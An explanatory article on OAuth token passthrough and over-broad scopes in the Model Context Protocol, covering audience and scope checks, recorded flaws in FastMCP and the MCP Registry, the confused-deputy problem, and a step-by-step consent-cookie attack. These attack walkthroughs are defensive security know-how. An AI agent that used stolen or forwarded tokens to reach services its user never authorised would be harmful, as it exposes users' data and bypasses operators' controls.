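# Token passthrough and over-broad scopes in agent tool protocols

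## How agents get permission to use tools

Token passthrough and over-broad scopes are two weaknesses in how AI agents prove to other software that they may act for someone. To read a user's files or send the user's mail, an agent presents an access token, a credential that states what its holder may do, on which service, and until when. Token passthrough happens when a tool server accepts a client's token without checking that it was issued for that server, then forwards it to another service. A scope is a named permission that a token carries. It is over-broad when it allows much more than the task needs, such as full control of a file store for an agent that only has to read one document. Either practice lets a thief or a misled agent do more with a single token.

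Much of the guidance on token passthrough and over-broad scopes concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools and data. Its first version was released in November 2024. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), monthly downloads of the protocol's software development kits had quadrupled that year to more than 400 million by July. In MCP, a tool is a function with a name and a description of its inputs, and the language model inside the agent decides when to call it.

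### Who takes part

MCP takes its permission system for remote servers from OAuth 2.1, the draft successor to the framework behind the "allow this app to use your account" screens on websites. Under OAuth, the application gets a limited token instead of the user's password.

The user, called the resource owner in OAuth, owns the files, calendar or mailbox the agent needs to access. The MCP client is the part of the agent application that connects to a tool server and presents a token to it. The MCP server, a resource server in OAuth terms, offers the tools and checks tokens but does not have to issue them. The authorisation server signs the user in, asks for consent and issues the token to the client. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, compares the authorisation server to a passport office and the MCP server to a bouncer, and warns that treating the two as one leads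 to errors.

An MCP server usually calls an upstream API, such as a cloud file store, to do its work. (Some of the guidance calls this API "downstream".) The upstream API may well have its own authorisation server. A single tool call can therefore rely on two separate grants of permission, one between the client and the MCP server and another between the MCP server and the upstream API, but token passthrough merges them into one.

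Take a company's MCP server at `https://mcp.example.com`, with 12 tools behind six scopes:

| Scope | Tools | What the tools do |
|---|---|---|
| `files:read` | 3 | list, search and open files |
| `files:write` | 2 | save and delete files |
| `calendar:read` | 2 | list events, look up free time |
| `calendar:write` | 1 | create an event |
| `mail:send` | 1 | send a message |
| `admin:users` | 3 | add users, remove them, change their roles |

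The company's authorisation server is at `https://auth.example.com`. A separate storage provider stores the files, and the MCP server accesses them through that provider's API.

### One authorisation, from refusal to tool call

A user asks an agent to summarise a contract in the file store. The agent's MCP client has never contacted this server and holds no token for it. It sends the request anyway, which is the correct behaviour, since the client has no other reliable way to learn where tokens for this server come from. The server refuses with HTTP status 401 and a header that tells the client where to look next. In the example that Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* gives, this header, `WWW-Authenticate`, carries two values. The `scope` value, `files:read`, is the permission that the request needs. The `resource_metadata` value is the address of a short public document about the server,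 and the client fetches it:

```json
{
  "resource": "https://mcp.example.com",
  "authorization_servers": ["https://auth.example.com"],
  "scopes_supported": ["files:read"]
}
```

Once the client knows which authorisation server to use, it fetches a second document from that server. This document lists the addresses for sign-in and for issuing tokens, and the security features the server supports. The two fetches replace a configuration file and make it harder for anyone to send the agent to the wrong authorisation server.

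The client also needs an identifier. If the two sides have an existing relationship, an administrator has registered one in advance. Otherwise, the client usually uses a Client ID Metadata Document. Its identifier is then a web address where the agent's developer publishes the application's name and the addresses to which the authorisation server may send replies. Dissanayaka notes that this only identifies the client, and that the authorisation server must still decide whether to trust it.

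Next the client opens the user's browser at the authorisation server, with a request whose main parameters look like this:

```
client_id      = https://agent.example.org/client.json
redirect_uri   = http://localhost:3000/callback
scope          = files:read
resource       = https://mcp.example.com
code_challenge = (hash of a one-time secret)
```

The client uses the `scope` line to request a permission and the `resource` line to name the server where it intends to use that permission. The Model Context Protocol requires clients to send `resource` even if the authorisation server ignores it.

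The user signs in, sees a page that names the application and the permission, and approves. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the client with a temporary code and, in most up-to-date deployments, its own identifier. The client checks that this identifier matches the one it recorded at the start, because an attacker who controls one authorisation server could otherwise trick the client into handing over a code issued by another. To exchange the code for a token, the client also sends the one-time secret whose hash it sent earlier, and it names the `resource` again. Requiring the secret, a technique called Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE), prevents someone who intercepts only the code from redeeming it.

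Back comes an access token, and perhaps a refresh token, with which the client can obtain new access tokens later without troubling the user. The client repeats its original request with one line added:

```http
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOiJIUzI1NiIs...
```

The MCP server checks the token, runs the file-opening tool, fetches the contract from the storage provider with a separate credential, and returns the text. The client must also attach its token to every later request.

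The user took part in this only once. Dissanayaka points out that OAuth captures consent when access is granted, while the agent may act hundreds of calls later, in ways the user never pictured. In an ordinary web application, the person who clicks "approve" and the program that makes the call are nearly the same actor. With an agent, they are separate actors, so the limits written into the token have to substitute for the user's judgement on every later call. Some agents act without a user. For these, OAuth has a different procedure, in which the application obtains a token in its own name, for example to check a shop's inventory.

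### What a token contains

The MCP rules leave the format of the token open. It may be a random string that means nothing to the MCP server until the server looks it up with the authorisation server. Very often it is a JSON Web Token, a small set of named statements, or claims, with the authorisation server's signature attached. Anyone who holds one can decode and read it, but any alteration breaks the signature. Decoded, the token from the example would contain something like this:

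```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "client_id": "https://agent.example.org/client.json",
  "aud": "https://mcp.example.com",
  "scope": "files:read",
  "iat": 1785747600,
  "exp": 1785751200
}
```

`iss` is the issuer, the authorisation server that made the token. The MCP server uses it to find the key for checking the token's signature, and should reject tokens from issuers it does not recognise. `sub` is the subject, the user the client acts for. GitHub advises server developers to map this value to an internal user profile and look up the user's actual permissions there, because signing in does not entitle a user to everything on the server. `client_id` identifies the agent application, which is useful for logs and for blocking a misbehaving client without blocking the user.

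`aud` is the audience, the service for which the authorisation server issued the token. Its value here matches the `resource` parameter that the client sent. `scope` holds the permission that the user approved. The last two claims give the times, in seconds since 1970, when the server issued the token (09:00 UTC on 3 August 2026) and when it expires (10:00 the same day).

A scope sets an upper limit on what a token allows. `files:read` gives access to the three reading tools, but it should not give access to a colleague's private folder that the user could not open themselves. The Model Context Protocol (2025) security guidance lists relying on a token's scopes without authorisation logic on the server as a mistake.

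None of these claims ties the token to whoever is sending it. The `client_id` records which application received the token, but it is a bearer token, which means anyone who obtains it can use it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that an attacker who finds a token in a client's storage, or in a server's cache or logs, can make requests that look legitimate. The protocol therefore requires clients to keep tokens out of web addresses, which servers routinely log. It also recommends that authorisation servers issue short-lived tokens, so that a stolen token stops working even if nobody has noticed the theft.

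### Audience and scope

Audience settles where a token is good. Scope settles what it permits there.

With the example token, a client can call the three file-reading tools at `https://mcp.example.com`. If the client tries to delete a file, the server should return status 403, because the token is valid there but lacks the `files:write` scope. If the client sends the token to another server, that server should return 401, because the token isn't valid there.

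That holds even if the other server also has a scope called `files:read`. Each service chooses its own scope names, and different services often choose the same obvious ones. Suppose a second company department runs a server for personnel records, which accepts tokens from the same `https://auth.example.com` and also uses `files:read`. The example token has a valid signature there, has not expired, and has a matching scope. Only its `aud` claim shows that it was issued for a different server, so a server that skips the audience check will give personnel files to an agent whose user agreed to something else.

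A token's audience and scope limits can fail independently, so fixing one does not fix the other. A token with the right audience but an omnibus scope, a single scope such as `full-access` that covers many unrelated permissions, is useless at other services but gives access to all 12 tools at this one, including the three that manage user accounts. If a token has only the `files:read` scope but several services accept it without an audience check, its holder can't delete anything but can read files at all of those services. Token passthrough defeats the audience limit, while omnibus scopes and wildcard scopes such as `files:*` defeat the scope limit.

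### Where the rules apply

In the Model Context Protocol specification, as in internet standards, MUST marks an absolute requirement and SHOULD marks one that an implementer may set aside for good reason. Most of the specification's requirements on tokens are MUSTs, but authorisation itself is optional. If a server uses authorisation and clients reach it over HTTP, it SHOULD follow the OAuth procedure. An operator who protects an HTTP server with a home-made scheme of fixed keys is therefore going against only a recommendation, and it is not clear that the strict rules on audience apply to that server.

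When a server runs on the user's own machine, the client starts it as a local program and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output (the stdio transport). These servers SHOULD NOT use the OAuth procedure. They take credentials from their environment, typically an API key that the user has pasted into a configuration file. The client sends the server no token, so there is none to pass through, but the server's own credential can still be too broad. An API key with full rights over a user's cloud storage is just as dangerous as an OAuth token with the same rights, and it often has no expiry date.

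The specification also does not cover how the authorisation server works internally. MCP can require the client to name a `resource` and the MCP server to check the audience, but audience binding depends on whether the authorisation server, which another company may have written, supports it.

### How the rules developed

The 5 November 2024 revision of the Model Context Protocol had no authorisation framework. The maintainers added one in the next revision, and the March 2025 changelog lists it first among the major changes (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The new framework made PKCE compulsory and required servers to validate tokens as OAuth 2.1 specifies. It had no explicit rule about token audience and no ban on passthrough, so developers had to look to the OAuth documents for guidance on either.

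In the March text's worked example, the MCP server also acted as the authorisation server, which may explain some of the confusion between the two roles. Where a third party handled the sign-in, the Model Context Protocol (2025) procedure had the MCP server keep the third party's token and issue its own token to the client. The text therefore included a design with two separate tokens from the start, but only for that case, and it did not yet forbid token passthrough.

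Both rules date from June 2025. The Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog for that month classifies MCP servers as resource servers and requires clients to send the `resource` parameter, which is meant to keep malicious servers from obtaining tokens. Aaron Parecki (2025), an editor of the OAuth 2.1 draft, wrote on the day of the change that MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens or sign users in. The ban on passthrough is in the authorisation text (Model Context Protocol, 2025), under which a server "MUST NOT pass through the token it received from the MCP client" and must reject any token not meant for it. The changelog has no separate entry for the ban, only a line about clarified security considerations and a new page of best practices.

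The official security page covered token passthrough before it covered scope minimisation. Glama's *Security Best Practices*, a repost of the June version, has a section on token passthrough but none on the breadth of scopes. By the November 2025 revision, the official page had a section on scopes, which listed wildcard and omnibus scopes as common mistakes. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) records this addition only as an update to the security guidance. Its entry on incremental consent, which lets a client start with few scopes and request more when it needs them, is more visible.

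The guidance on scopes is weaker than the rules on audience. A server that accepts a token meant for another service, or forwards its client's token, violates a MUST requirement. Requesting the fewest scopes needed is only a SHOULD for clients, and a server that offers `files:*` makes a listed mistake but violates no requirement. The current text even requires servers to handle hierarchies in which a broad scope implies narrower ones, which presupposes that broad scopes will exist. The difference is reasonable, because whether a token names the right server is a yes-or-no question, while how much permission is too much depends on the task.

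The July 2026 revision changed much of the protocol but added no new rule on token audience or passthrough. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the check on the issuer's identifier described above, a rule that clients keep the credentials from each authorisation server separate, and the removal of sessions. The revision also deprecates Dynamic Client Registration, an older way for clients to obtain identifiers automatically. Dissanayaka presents this release as the one that turned the lessons of audience confusion into firm requirements, but the changelogs date that step to June 2025. A server that still accepts tokens issued for other services violates every revision published since then.

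Organizations outside the MCP project have also addressed related risks. OWASP, a foundation known for its lists of web security flaws, includes token mismanagement and privilege escalation through "scope creep" in its MCP Top 10. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, covers identity and access management in its white paper on MCP security.

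## Checking that a token was issued to the server that receives it

An MCP server may accept a token only if the authorisation server issued it for that MCP server. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, servers "MUST NOT accept or transit any other tokens", where "transit" means forwarding a token to another service.

Clients must not send an MCP server any token except one issued by that server's own authorisation server. This rule concerns who issued the token, while the server's rule concerns which service the token is for. The file server and the personnel server in the running example share `https://auth.example.com`, so a client that sends its personnel token to the file server obeys this rule, but the file server must still refuse the token. The client does break another requirement, because the `resource` it names when it asks for a token must be the server where it intends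 to use it. An attacker's client will ignore all of these rules, so the protection depends on the server's check.

### Why a genuine token can be the wrong one

A company's authorisation server may issue tokens for dozens of services and sign them all with the same key. Each token will then pass the signature check at every one of those services. Its expiry time limits how long it works but not which services will accept it.

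According to *RFC 8707*, the internet standard by Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig that defines the `resource` parameter, one of the assumptions on which bearer tokens depend is that each token is valid only at a specific resource. Otherwise, any service that receives a token can use it at the other services that accept it. Scopes are a poor substitute for this restriction because, as Campbell and colleagues note, scope names in real use, such as `email` or `channels:read`, mostly describe the kind of access and not where it applies.

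The problem is older than agents. Many websites let people log in with an account they hold elsewhere, and some early versions relied on an access token alone. The website received a token from the browser, looked up its owner with the identity provider, and signed that person in. The provider identified the owner correctly, but the website did not check which application the token was for. This allowed an attack called token substitution. For example, when someone logs in to a quiz app run by an attacker, the attacker receives a genuine token for that person and can present it to a shop that uses the same provider. The shop then opens the victim's account for the attacker.

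Access token injection is a related attack in which an attacker slips a leaked token into the reply that a client expects from the authorisation server. *RFC 9700*, the current guide to best practice in OAuth security, concludes that a client using plain OAuth cannot detect this, because nothing ties the token to the transaction or the browser. OpenID Connect, the sign-in layer built on OAuth, addresses the problem by adding a signed token that contains a hash of the access token. The attacker would have to replace both tokens, and cannot forge the signed one.

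For access tokens in general, Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that the authorisation server restrict each token to one resource server, or to a small set where one is not feasible. Every resource server then has to check, on every request, that the token was meant for it. They advise against instead relying on clients to send tokens only to resource servers on a list published by the authorisation server, because research had found that a large share of clients omit security checks or implement them incorrectly, and because clients far outnumber servers. That reasoning fits MCP well, since anyone can write a client.

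### How the audience gets into the token

The client names the MCP server in the `resource` parameter of both its authorisation request and its token request. The value in the authorisation request covers everything the user is about to approve, while the value in the token request covers only the token being requested. In an example from Campbell and colleagues, a user approves access to a calendar service and a contacts service together. The client requests an access token for the calendar, and later uses its refresh token to get a separate access token for contacts.

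The value of the `resource` parameter must be an absolute address that starts with `https://` and has no `#fragment`. An authorisation server that doesn't recognise the address, or won't issue tokens for it, can refuse the request with the error `invalid_target`. RFC 8707 allows a client to leave the parameter out, but MCP requires it.

The authorisation server then writes the audience into the token. Bertocci's *RFC 9068*, which standardises the layout of access tokens in JSON Web Token format, makes the `aud` claim compulsory and recommends that it have the same value as `resource`. If the client sent no `resource`, the authorisation server must fill in a default, preferably inferred from the requested scopes. It must also use a different `aud` value for each resource, and one of the vulnerabilities below shows why this matters.

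Both standards have only a SHOULD for carrying the `resource` value over into the token, which makes this the weakest step in the chain.

### The server's checks

Bertocci's checks all have to pass, and the standard doesn't depend on their order. It makes sense to verify the signature first, because until then the claims are just text that anyone could have typed. (The one exception is `iss`, which the server needs in order to find the key.) For the server at `https://mcp.example.com`, the sequence looks like this:

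| Check | What the server requires | Reply on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | It verifies with a key that the authorisation server publishes; an unsigned token always fails | 401 |
| Issuer | `iss` is exactly `https://auth.example.com` | 401 |
| Expiry | The current time is before `exp`, give or take a few minutes for clocks that disagree | 401 |
| Audience | `aud` contains `https://mcp.example.com` | 401 |
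| Scope | `scope` includes the permission that this tool needs | 403 |

RFC 9068 also requires the server to check that the token's header identifies it as an access token. Without this check, a server could mistake an OpenID Connect ID token for an access token, since the ID token may have a valid signature from the same issuer. An ID token identifies the signed-in user to a client but doesn't authorize any calls.

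A 401 status code sends the client back to get a new token, while a 403 for insufficient scope leads it to ask the user for more permissions. If a server reported a wrong audience as a 403, the client would ask the user to approve wider access, and the new token could still be for the wrong server.

### A substituted token, with and without the audience check

Suppose the company also has a room-booking service at `https://rooms.example.com`. It trusts the same authorisation server and happens to use the same calendar scope names. A user signs in to the booking app, which gets this token:

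```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "client_id": "https://booking.example.org/client.json",
  "aud": "https://rooms.example.com",
  "scope": "calendar:read calendar:write",
  "iat": 1785747600,
  "exp": 1785751200
}
```

The booking service logs its incoming requests, including their tokens, and an attacker obtains the log. At 09:20 the attacker sends the token to `https://mcp.example.com` with a request to list the user's events.

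If the server skips the audience check, the token passes the other checks. The signature verifies, the issuer matches, the token has 40 minutes left, and `calendar:read` is the scope the tool needs. Looking up the user's own permissions doesn't help either, because `user-4821` is allowed to see that calendar. The server returns the events. Until 10:00 the attacker can use all three calendar tools, including the one that creates events, although the user never authorized any application to access the MCP server.

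If the server does check the audience claim, it finds `https://rooms.example.com` instead of its own address and replies with a 401 without running the tool. The attacker can't change the claim without invalidating the signature. The stolen token still works at the booking service, so somebody has to deal with the theft there.

An attacker can also set up a counterfeit server and collect the tokens that clients send to it. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that this requires a client that learns the server's address at runtime instead of having it built in. Such clients were a special case for much of OAuth's history, but they are normal in MCP because users add servers by address. The defence is to set the token's audience to the address the client actually connects to. A token obtained for `https://evil.example` then has that address in its `aud` claim, so the real server will reject it if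 the attacker presents it there.

### Failures on record

FastMCP is a widely used Python framework for building MCP servers. Its OAuth Proxy component issues tokens to MCP clients after the user signs in with an outside provider such as GitHub. GitHub's *FastMCP OAuth Proxy token reuse across MCP servers* (2026) describes how the proxy ignored the `resource` parameter and issued tokens for the address the developer had configured, regardless of which server the client named.

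An attacker could exploit this by running a malicious MCP server that advertised the honest proxy as its own authorisation server. A victim who connected to the malicious server would sign in at the proxy, and the client would then send the attacker a token that the honest server accepted. In the demonstration that accompanied the report, the honest server answered the attacker's request with a success response (200). The advisory text rates the severity as medium because the consent page showed the honest server's name, so an alert user might have noticed the mismatch, but the database entry lists it as high. The developers fixed the flaw in version 2.14.2. *CVE-2025-69196*, MITRE's entry in the public vulnerability catalogue, notes that proof-of-concept code exists.

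An audience check at the honest server would not have caught this attack, because every token named that server. The check works only if the token names the correct server. The advisory recommends issuing each token for the server that the client asked for. Refusing to issue tokens for unknown addresses would also work, and Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest it for authorisation servers that know all of their resource servers.

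The MCP Registry, a catalogue where developers publish their MCP servers, had a related flaw. Its publishing tool can log in with an identity token from GitHub's build system. The registry checked the token's audience, but every copy of the registry software checked for the same fixed string, `mcp-registry`. GitHub (2026) explains that anyone who ran one copy could take a token that a developer had sent there and replay it at another to gain permission to publish under that developer's name. The developer first had to log in to the wrong registry, such as a test copy or one that the attacker controlled, and GitHub rates the flaw as low severity. Version 1.7.6 fixed it.

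A missing issuer check exposes the client to attack before any token is issued. The security researcher Billieres reported that an MCP software development kit did not check whether the issuer named in an authorisation server's metadata matched the address where the client had looked for it. A malicious MCP server could therefore supply metadata that mixed real and false addresses. The user would see the genuine Google or GitHub login page, but the client would send the attacker both the authorisation code and the one-time PKCE secret, so PKCE would give no protection.

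It is hard to say how common such mistakes are. WorkOS (2026), a vendor of sign-in software, says that both the `resource` parameter and server-side audience validation are still widely omitted. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in each server. Their nine types of flaw did not include a missing audience check, so the study gives no rate for it. Testing for a missing check from outside would be awkward, because the tester needs a genuine token that the same authorisation server issued for something else.

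In their wider survey, Zhou and colleagues identified 7,973 live servers. About 41% offered their tools with no authentication, 29% used fixed tokens or API keys, and only 2,428, about 30%, used OAuth. The rest probably have no token audience to check, so the rule would not apply to them.

### Where the rule is hard to apply

#### An authorisation server that ignores the resource parameter

The most troublesome case is probably one described by Zuplo, which sells API gateways, in which the identity provider issues a token whose audience is the provider itself or the company's general API. The MCP server must reject such a token, which locks out legitimate users. A developer in a hurry may then add the provider's generic audience to the list of accepted values. This stops the error but also removes the protection, because tokens for many other services are likely to carry the same value.

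It is better for the provider to put a fixed audience, unique to this MCP server, into the tokens meant for it. Some providers may be able to choose the audience from the requested scopes, as RFC 9068 suggests. If the provider can't set an audience, scope names that exist only for this server, such as `mcp-files:read`, might work instead. The Model Context Protocol security text does not rule this out, since a server may "otherwise verify" that it is the intended recipient.

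Either arrangement can satisfy the server's rule and keep out the booking-service token, but neither stops a counterfeit server, because the provider writes the same audience into the token whatever address the client gave. This was the FastMCP flaw. An operator who wants both protections needs an authorisation server that acts on the parameter. This server can be placed in front of the existing provider if necessary.

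#### An audience that is not a web address

RFC 8707 lets the authorisation server translate the address it receives into a more abstract identifier. LoginRadius' *Access Token Claims*, the documentation of a commercial identity service, shows a token with the audience `api://payment_gateway`. The rule is easy to meet in this case, because the operator configures the MCP server with its own identifier and the server compares the token's audience against it.

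Safety depends on how the authorisation server translates the address into an identifier. If it keeps a table that maps `https://mcp.example.com` to `api://company-files`, a request that names a counterfeit address fails because the table has no entry for it. If it attaches the identifier without checking the address, the counterfeit server gets a usable token. The identifier must also be unique to one deployment, which `mcp-registry` was not.

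#### Opaque tokens

When a token is a random string, the MCP server looks it up with the authorisation server, a procedure called introspection, and gets back a description:

```json
{
  "active": true,
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "aud": "https://rooms.example.com",
  "scope": "calendar:read calendar:write"
}
```

The first line is easy to misread, because `active` means only that the token is valid somewhere. A server that checks nothing else repeats the mistake of the early login systems. This server should go on to check `aud` and refuse the token. If the reply contains no `aud`, the server should refuse the token unless it has other evidence that the token is meant for it. A server can therefore follow the rule, but it must either make an extra network request or reuse earlier replies and risk that one is out of date.

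#### Tokens with several audiences

A client can send more than one `resource` value, and `aud` can hold a list. The rule allows an MCP server to accept the token if its own address is in the list, but Campbell and colleagues warn that any service on the list can take the token and use it at any of the others. Each scope also applies at every listed service, so a client that requests a token with two scopes and three audiences is in effect requesting six grants, even if it needs only three.

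In the running example, a token for both the file server and the personnel server with the scope `files:read` would let its holder read contracts on the first and staff records on the second. Bertocci asks authorisation servers to make sure that each scope in such a token clearly belongs to one audience. Campbell and colleagues encourage clients to name a single resource per token. Since a client can get several tokens from one approval, I see little reason for an MCP client to request a token for more than one resource.

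#### Several servers on one host

Suppose the company splits its tools between `https://mcp.example.com/files` and `https://mcp.example.com/mail`. If both servers accept the audience `https://mcp.example.com`, a token for either works at both. MCP allows paths in these addresses and recommends that clients give the most specific address they can. Campbell and colleagues give the same advice for services that host many customers at one address, where the path may be all that separates one customer's data from another's. Each server then has to compare the whole address, including the path, because a check that `aud` merely begins with `https://mcp.example.com` would accept tokens issued for the other server.

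Implementations still differ on the details. In *OAuth Resource URI Validation Too Strict*, a bug report about the C# development kit, a developer complains that the client rejects a server on a subpath when the server's metadata gives only the base address. The TypeScript kit appears to be more lenient. The complaint is fair when a host has only one MCP server, because the base address is enough to identify it. On a shared host, strict checking is safer, and the operator should correct the metadata. Even a trailing slash can make two addresses differ in an exact comparison, so the specification recommends leaving it off.

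## Token passthrough: forwarding the caller's token to another service

An MCP server that has checked a client's token often needs to call an upstream API that also requires a token. In token passthrough, the server copies the client's `Authorization` header into the outgoing request. The MCP specification forbids this, although it is the easiest solution. It takes a line or two of code, the server stores no secrets, and the upstream API can identify the user.

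### Two faults under one name

The definition in Model Context Protocol's security guidance combines two faults, accepting a token without an audience check and forwarding it upstream. A server can commit either one alone. Suppose the storage provider in the running example has its API at `https://api.storage.example`:

| Audience of the client's token | What the file server does | Accepts a foreign token | Forwards the client's token |
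|---|---|---|---|
| `https://rooms.example.com` | Runs the tool with its own upstream credential | Yes | No |
| `https://mcp.example.com` | Sends the same token to the storage API | No | Yes |
| `https://api.storage.example` | Sends the same token to the storage API | Yes | Yes |

A server that forwards a token properly issued to it violates the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, even if the token passes every audience check. The specification's rule on forwarding is distinct from those checks and requires the upstream credential to be "a separate token, issued by the upstream authorization server". The MCP server can get one by acting as an OAuth client itself.

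Apollo MCP Server lets agents query a company's existing GraphQL API. According to Apollo GraphQL's *Limitations*, it validates each client's token and then by default passes it to the upstream API. An operator can turn forwarding off by setting `disable_auth_token_passthrough: true`.

Forwarding a properly issued token should fail. If the storage API checks audiences, it will find `https://mcp.example.com` in the `aud` claim and return a 401. The request succeeds only if the API skips that check, the API accepts the same audience as the MCP server, or the token names both services. Apollo GraphQL advises customers to use its product only with APIs that accept the same tokens and audiences. This prevents the rejections, but it also makes each token valid at two services.

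### The reasons for the ban

The guidance gives four groups of reasons, which vary considerably in strength. Most are stated in a sentence or two and leave out some premises.

#### Clients can bypass the server's controls

For passthrough to work, the client must hold a token that the upstream API accepts. Anyone with such a token can call the API directly, so the client can bypass any rate limits, request checks or monitoring that the company has put on its MCP server.

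Suppose the company's server allows 100 downloads an hour and refuses to open a folder called `legal`. A thief with the forwarded token can call `https://api.storage.example` directly, where neither restriction exists. A misled agent could do the same if it can send web requests some other way.

The argument is strong for a server meant to narrow what the upstream API allows, but weak for one that only translates tool calls into API requests. The second kind adds no controls to bypass, and the upstream API still enforces its own. The ban also can't stop a client from getting a storage token some other way, if the provider will issue one.

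A gateway can forward a client's token and still apply some controls if it identifies the caller separately. LiteLLM's *MCP OAuth Passthrough* describes two modes for a gateway between agents and MCP servers. In `true_passthrough` mode, the gateway forwards the client's token without identifying the caller, so it can't record spending, apply per-key rate limits or run safeguards that depend on the user's identity. The `oauth_delegate` mode also forwards the token but requires the caller to first present a separate LiteLLM credential, so the rate limits and spending records work. These controls still don't cover a client that calls the upstream server directly.

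#### Logs don't show who acted

To investigate an incident, a company needs to know which user, agent application and MCP server were involved. The guidance warns that a server may be unable to tell its clients apart if they send tokens issued upstream, and that the upstream API's logs may not show that the MCP server forwarded the request.

Whether the MCP server can identify the client in its own logs depends on the token format. The server can't identify the client from a random string issued by the storage provider, but a JSON Web Token may have a readable `client_id`. With either format, the storage provider's log would show `user-4821` and perhaps the agent application, but only a network address would identify the MCP server. If an attacker took over that server and used forwarded tokens to read extra files, the log would attribute those reads to the user. Kraishan (2026) makes the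 same point about attribution in *Same Name, Different Server*.

Some developers defend passthrough because of its logs. The tool rmcp-openapi-server turns existing web APIs into MCP tools, and its project discussion, *Token passthrough violates MCP specification*, compares passthrough with a single service account for all users. With passthrough, the upstream log at least records which user took each action, whereas with a shared account every action appears to come from the same place.

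Each side is right about what the other's logs omit. The guidance is more convincing when the alternative to passthrough is a token that records both identities, which token exchange can provide. If the only alternative is a shared account, passthrough probably gives investigators more useful information.

#### A stolen token opens several services

The guidance also argues that the upstream API trusts particular callers and may rely on assumptions about how they behave. It gives no example of such an assumption, so the argument is hard to assess. One possible example is a storage provider that lets requests from the company's server skip malware checks because the company promised to do them. If the server only forwards requests, nobody checks for malware.

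The more concrete argument is about theft. It needs only a leaked token and two services that accept it:

| Where the thief finds the token | With separate tokens, it works at | With one forwarded token, it works at |
|---|---|---|
| The client's storage | The MCP server | Both services |
| The storage API's logs | The storage API | Both services |

This is the strongest of the guidance's reasons. Separate tokens limit the damage from a leak at the client or the upstream API, but they can make the MCP server itself a more valuable target. A server that follows the rule has to store upstream credentials or obtain them on demand. The rmcp-openapi-server discussion warns that a server with stored credentials for every user becomes a "honey pot". An attacker who breaks into it might get long-lived refresh tokens for people who haven't used the agent in weeks, while a passthrough server may hold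 only the short-lived tokens of people using it at the time.

#### Controls are harder to add later

A server that starts as a simple proxy may later need its own access rules. If its clients already use upstream tokens, the operator then has to move every client to a different sign-in procedure. Using separate tokens for the server from the start avoids this migration.

This argument is about maintenance work, and some evidence supports it. An older LiteLLM setting, `delegate_auth_to_upstream`, used to let callers bypass the gateway's sign-in check. LiteLLM now requires a gateway credential alongside the upstream token, has deprecated the setting and tells customers to switch to one of its newer modes. Apollo GraphQL, which made forwarding the default, plans to add token exchange or separate sign-in procedures in a future release. The argument matters little for a small internal tool that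 will never need its own rules.

### The confused deputy

The guidance links token passthrough to the confused deputy, a program that is led to use its own authority for someone who lacks it. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true" story about a compiler at Tymshare, a computer time-sharing company.

The compiler was in a directory called `SYSX`. It recorded statistics in a file there, so the operating system gave it permission to write to any file in the directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, `(SYSX)BILL`, which was in the same directory. The user wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was, and it overwrote the billing records.

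As Hardy explains, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission for `SYSX`. It could not tell the operating system which one to use. The company first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and give permission to use it. The user would then have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and nobody could supply one for the billing file without already having access to it.

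Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, turns the story into a formal test. Let U be the user, D the deputy, and (o, r) an operation o on a resource r. Priv(U) and Priv(D) are the sets of operations that each may perform. D is a confused deputy if all of these are true:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U): the user may not perform the operation.
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D): the deputy may.
3. U sends D a request.
4. D performs (o, r) as a consequence of that request.

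Simple passthrough does not meet this definition. When a user asks to open their own contract and the server forwards the user's token, the user may perform that operation, so condition 1 is false. The server uses the caller's authority for the caller's request, much as Hardy's compiler could after the company added the system call.

Passthrough creates a confused deputy if the upstream API gives extra trust to requests from the MCP server. The guidance mentions an API that treats a token as if it came from the MCP server, or assumes that the token has already been validated. Suppose the storage API skips its audience check for requests from the company's network. It would reject a thief's booking-service token sent directly, but accept the same token through the MCP server because the server is on that network.

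A server that uses its own upstream credential instead of forwarding tokens needs to guard against the same problem, because it has authority that its users lack. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes a company gateway that sometimes calls other systems through a service account on a user's behalf. The gateway checks that the user is allowed to use the account before it attaches the account's credential. Without that check, any employee could do whatever the service account can do.

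A deputy can legitimately call an upstream service for a user who has no direct access to it. Gallo gives the example of a payment gateway, which moves money with banking permissions that the customer lacks. This is legitimate because the customer is entitled to cause the payment. Gallo calls the harmful case an "open passthrough", in which the deputy uses its own authority to do something the requester was not entitled to cause. The term is easy to confuse with token passthrough, which means forwarding the caller's token to another service.

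### The consent-cookie attack

The official guidance uses the heading "Confused Deputy Problem" for an attack on the sign-in process, which is separate from token passthrough. It affects MCP servers that act as a proxy for another company's API and also handle authorisation for their own clients. The attack needs four conditions:

- The MCP server uses one fixed client ID at the third party's authorisation server, whichever agent is connecting.
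- New MCP clients can register themselves automatically.
- After a user approves the fixed client ID, the third party sets a browser cookie and skips the consent page next time.
- The MCP server does not ask the user to approve each new MCP client.

Suppose the company's file server worked this way and used the client ID `company-mcp` at the storage provider. The attack would go like this:

1. A user connects an agent and approves `company-mcp`. The storage provider sets its consent cookie.
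2. An attacker registers a new client with the MCP server and gives `https://evil.example/callback` as its reply address.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts an authorisation for this client.
4. The user clicks, and the MCP server redirects the browser to the storage provider under the name `company-mcp`. The provider finds the cookie and doesn't ask for consent.
5. The MCP server sends an authorisation code for the new client to the attacker's address.
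6. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token and reaches the user's files through the MCP server.

PKCE doesn't help here, because the attacker started the process and knows the one-time secret.

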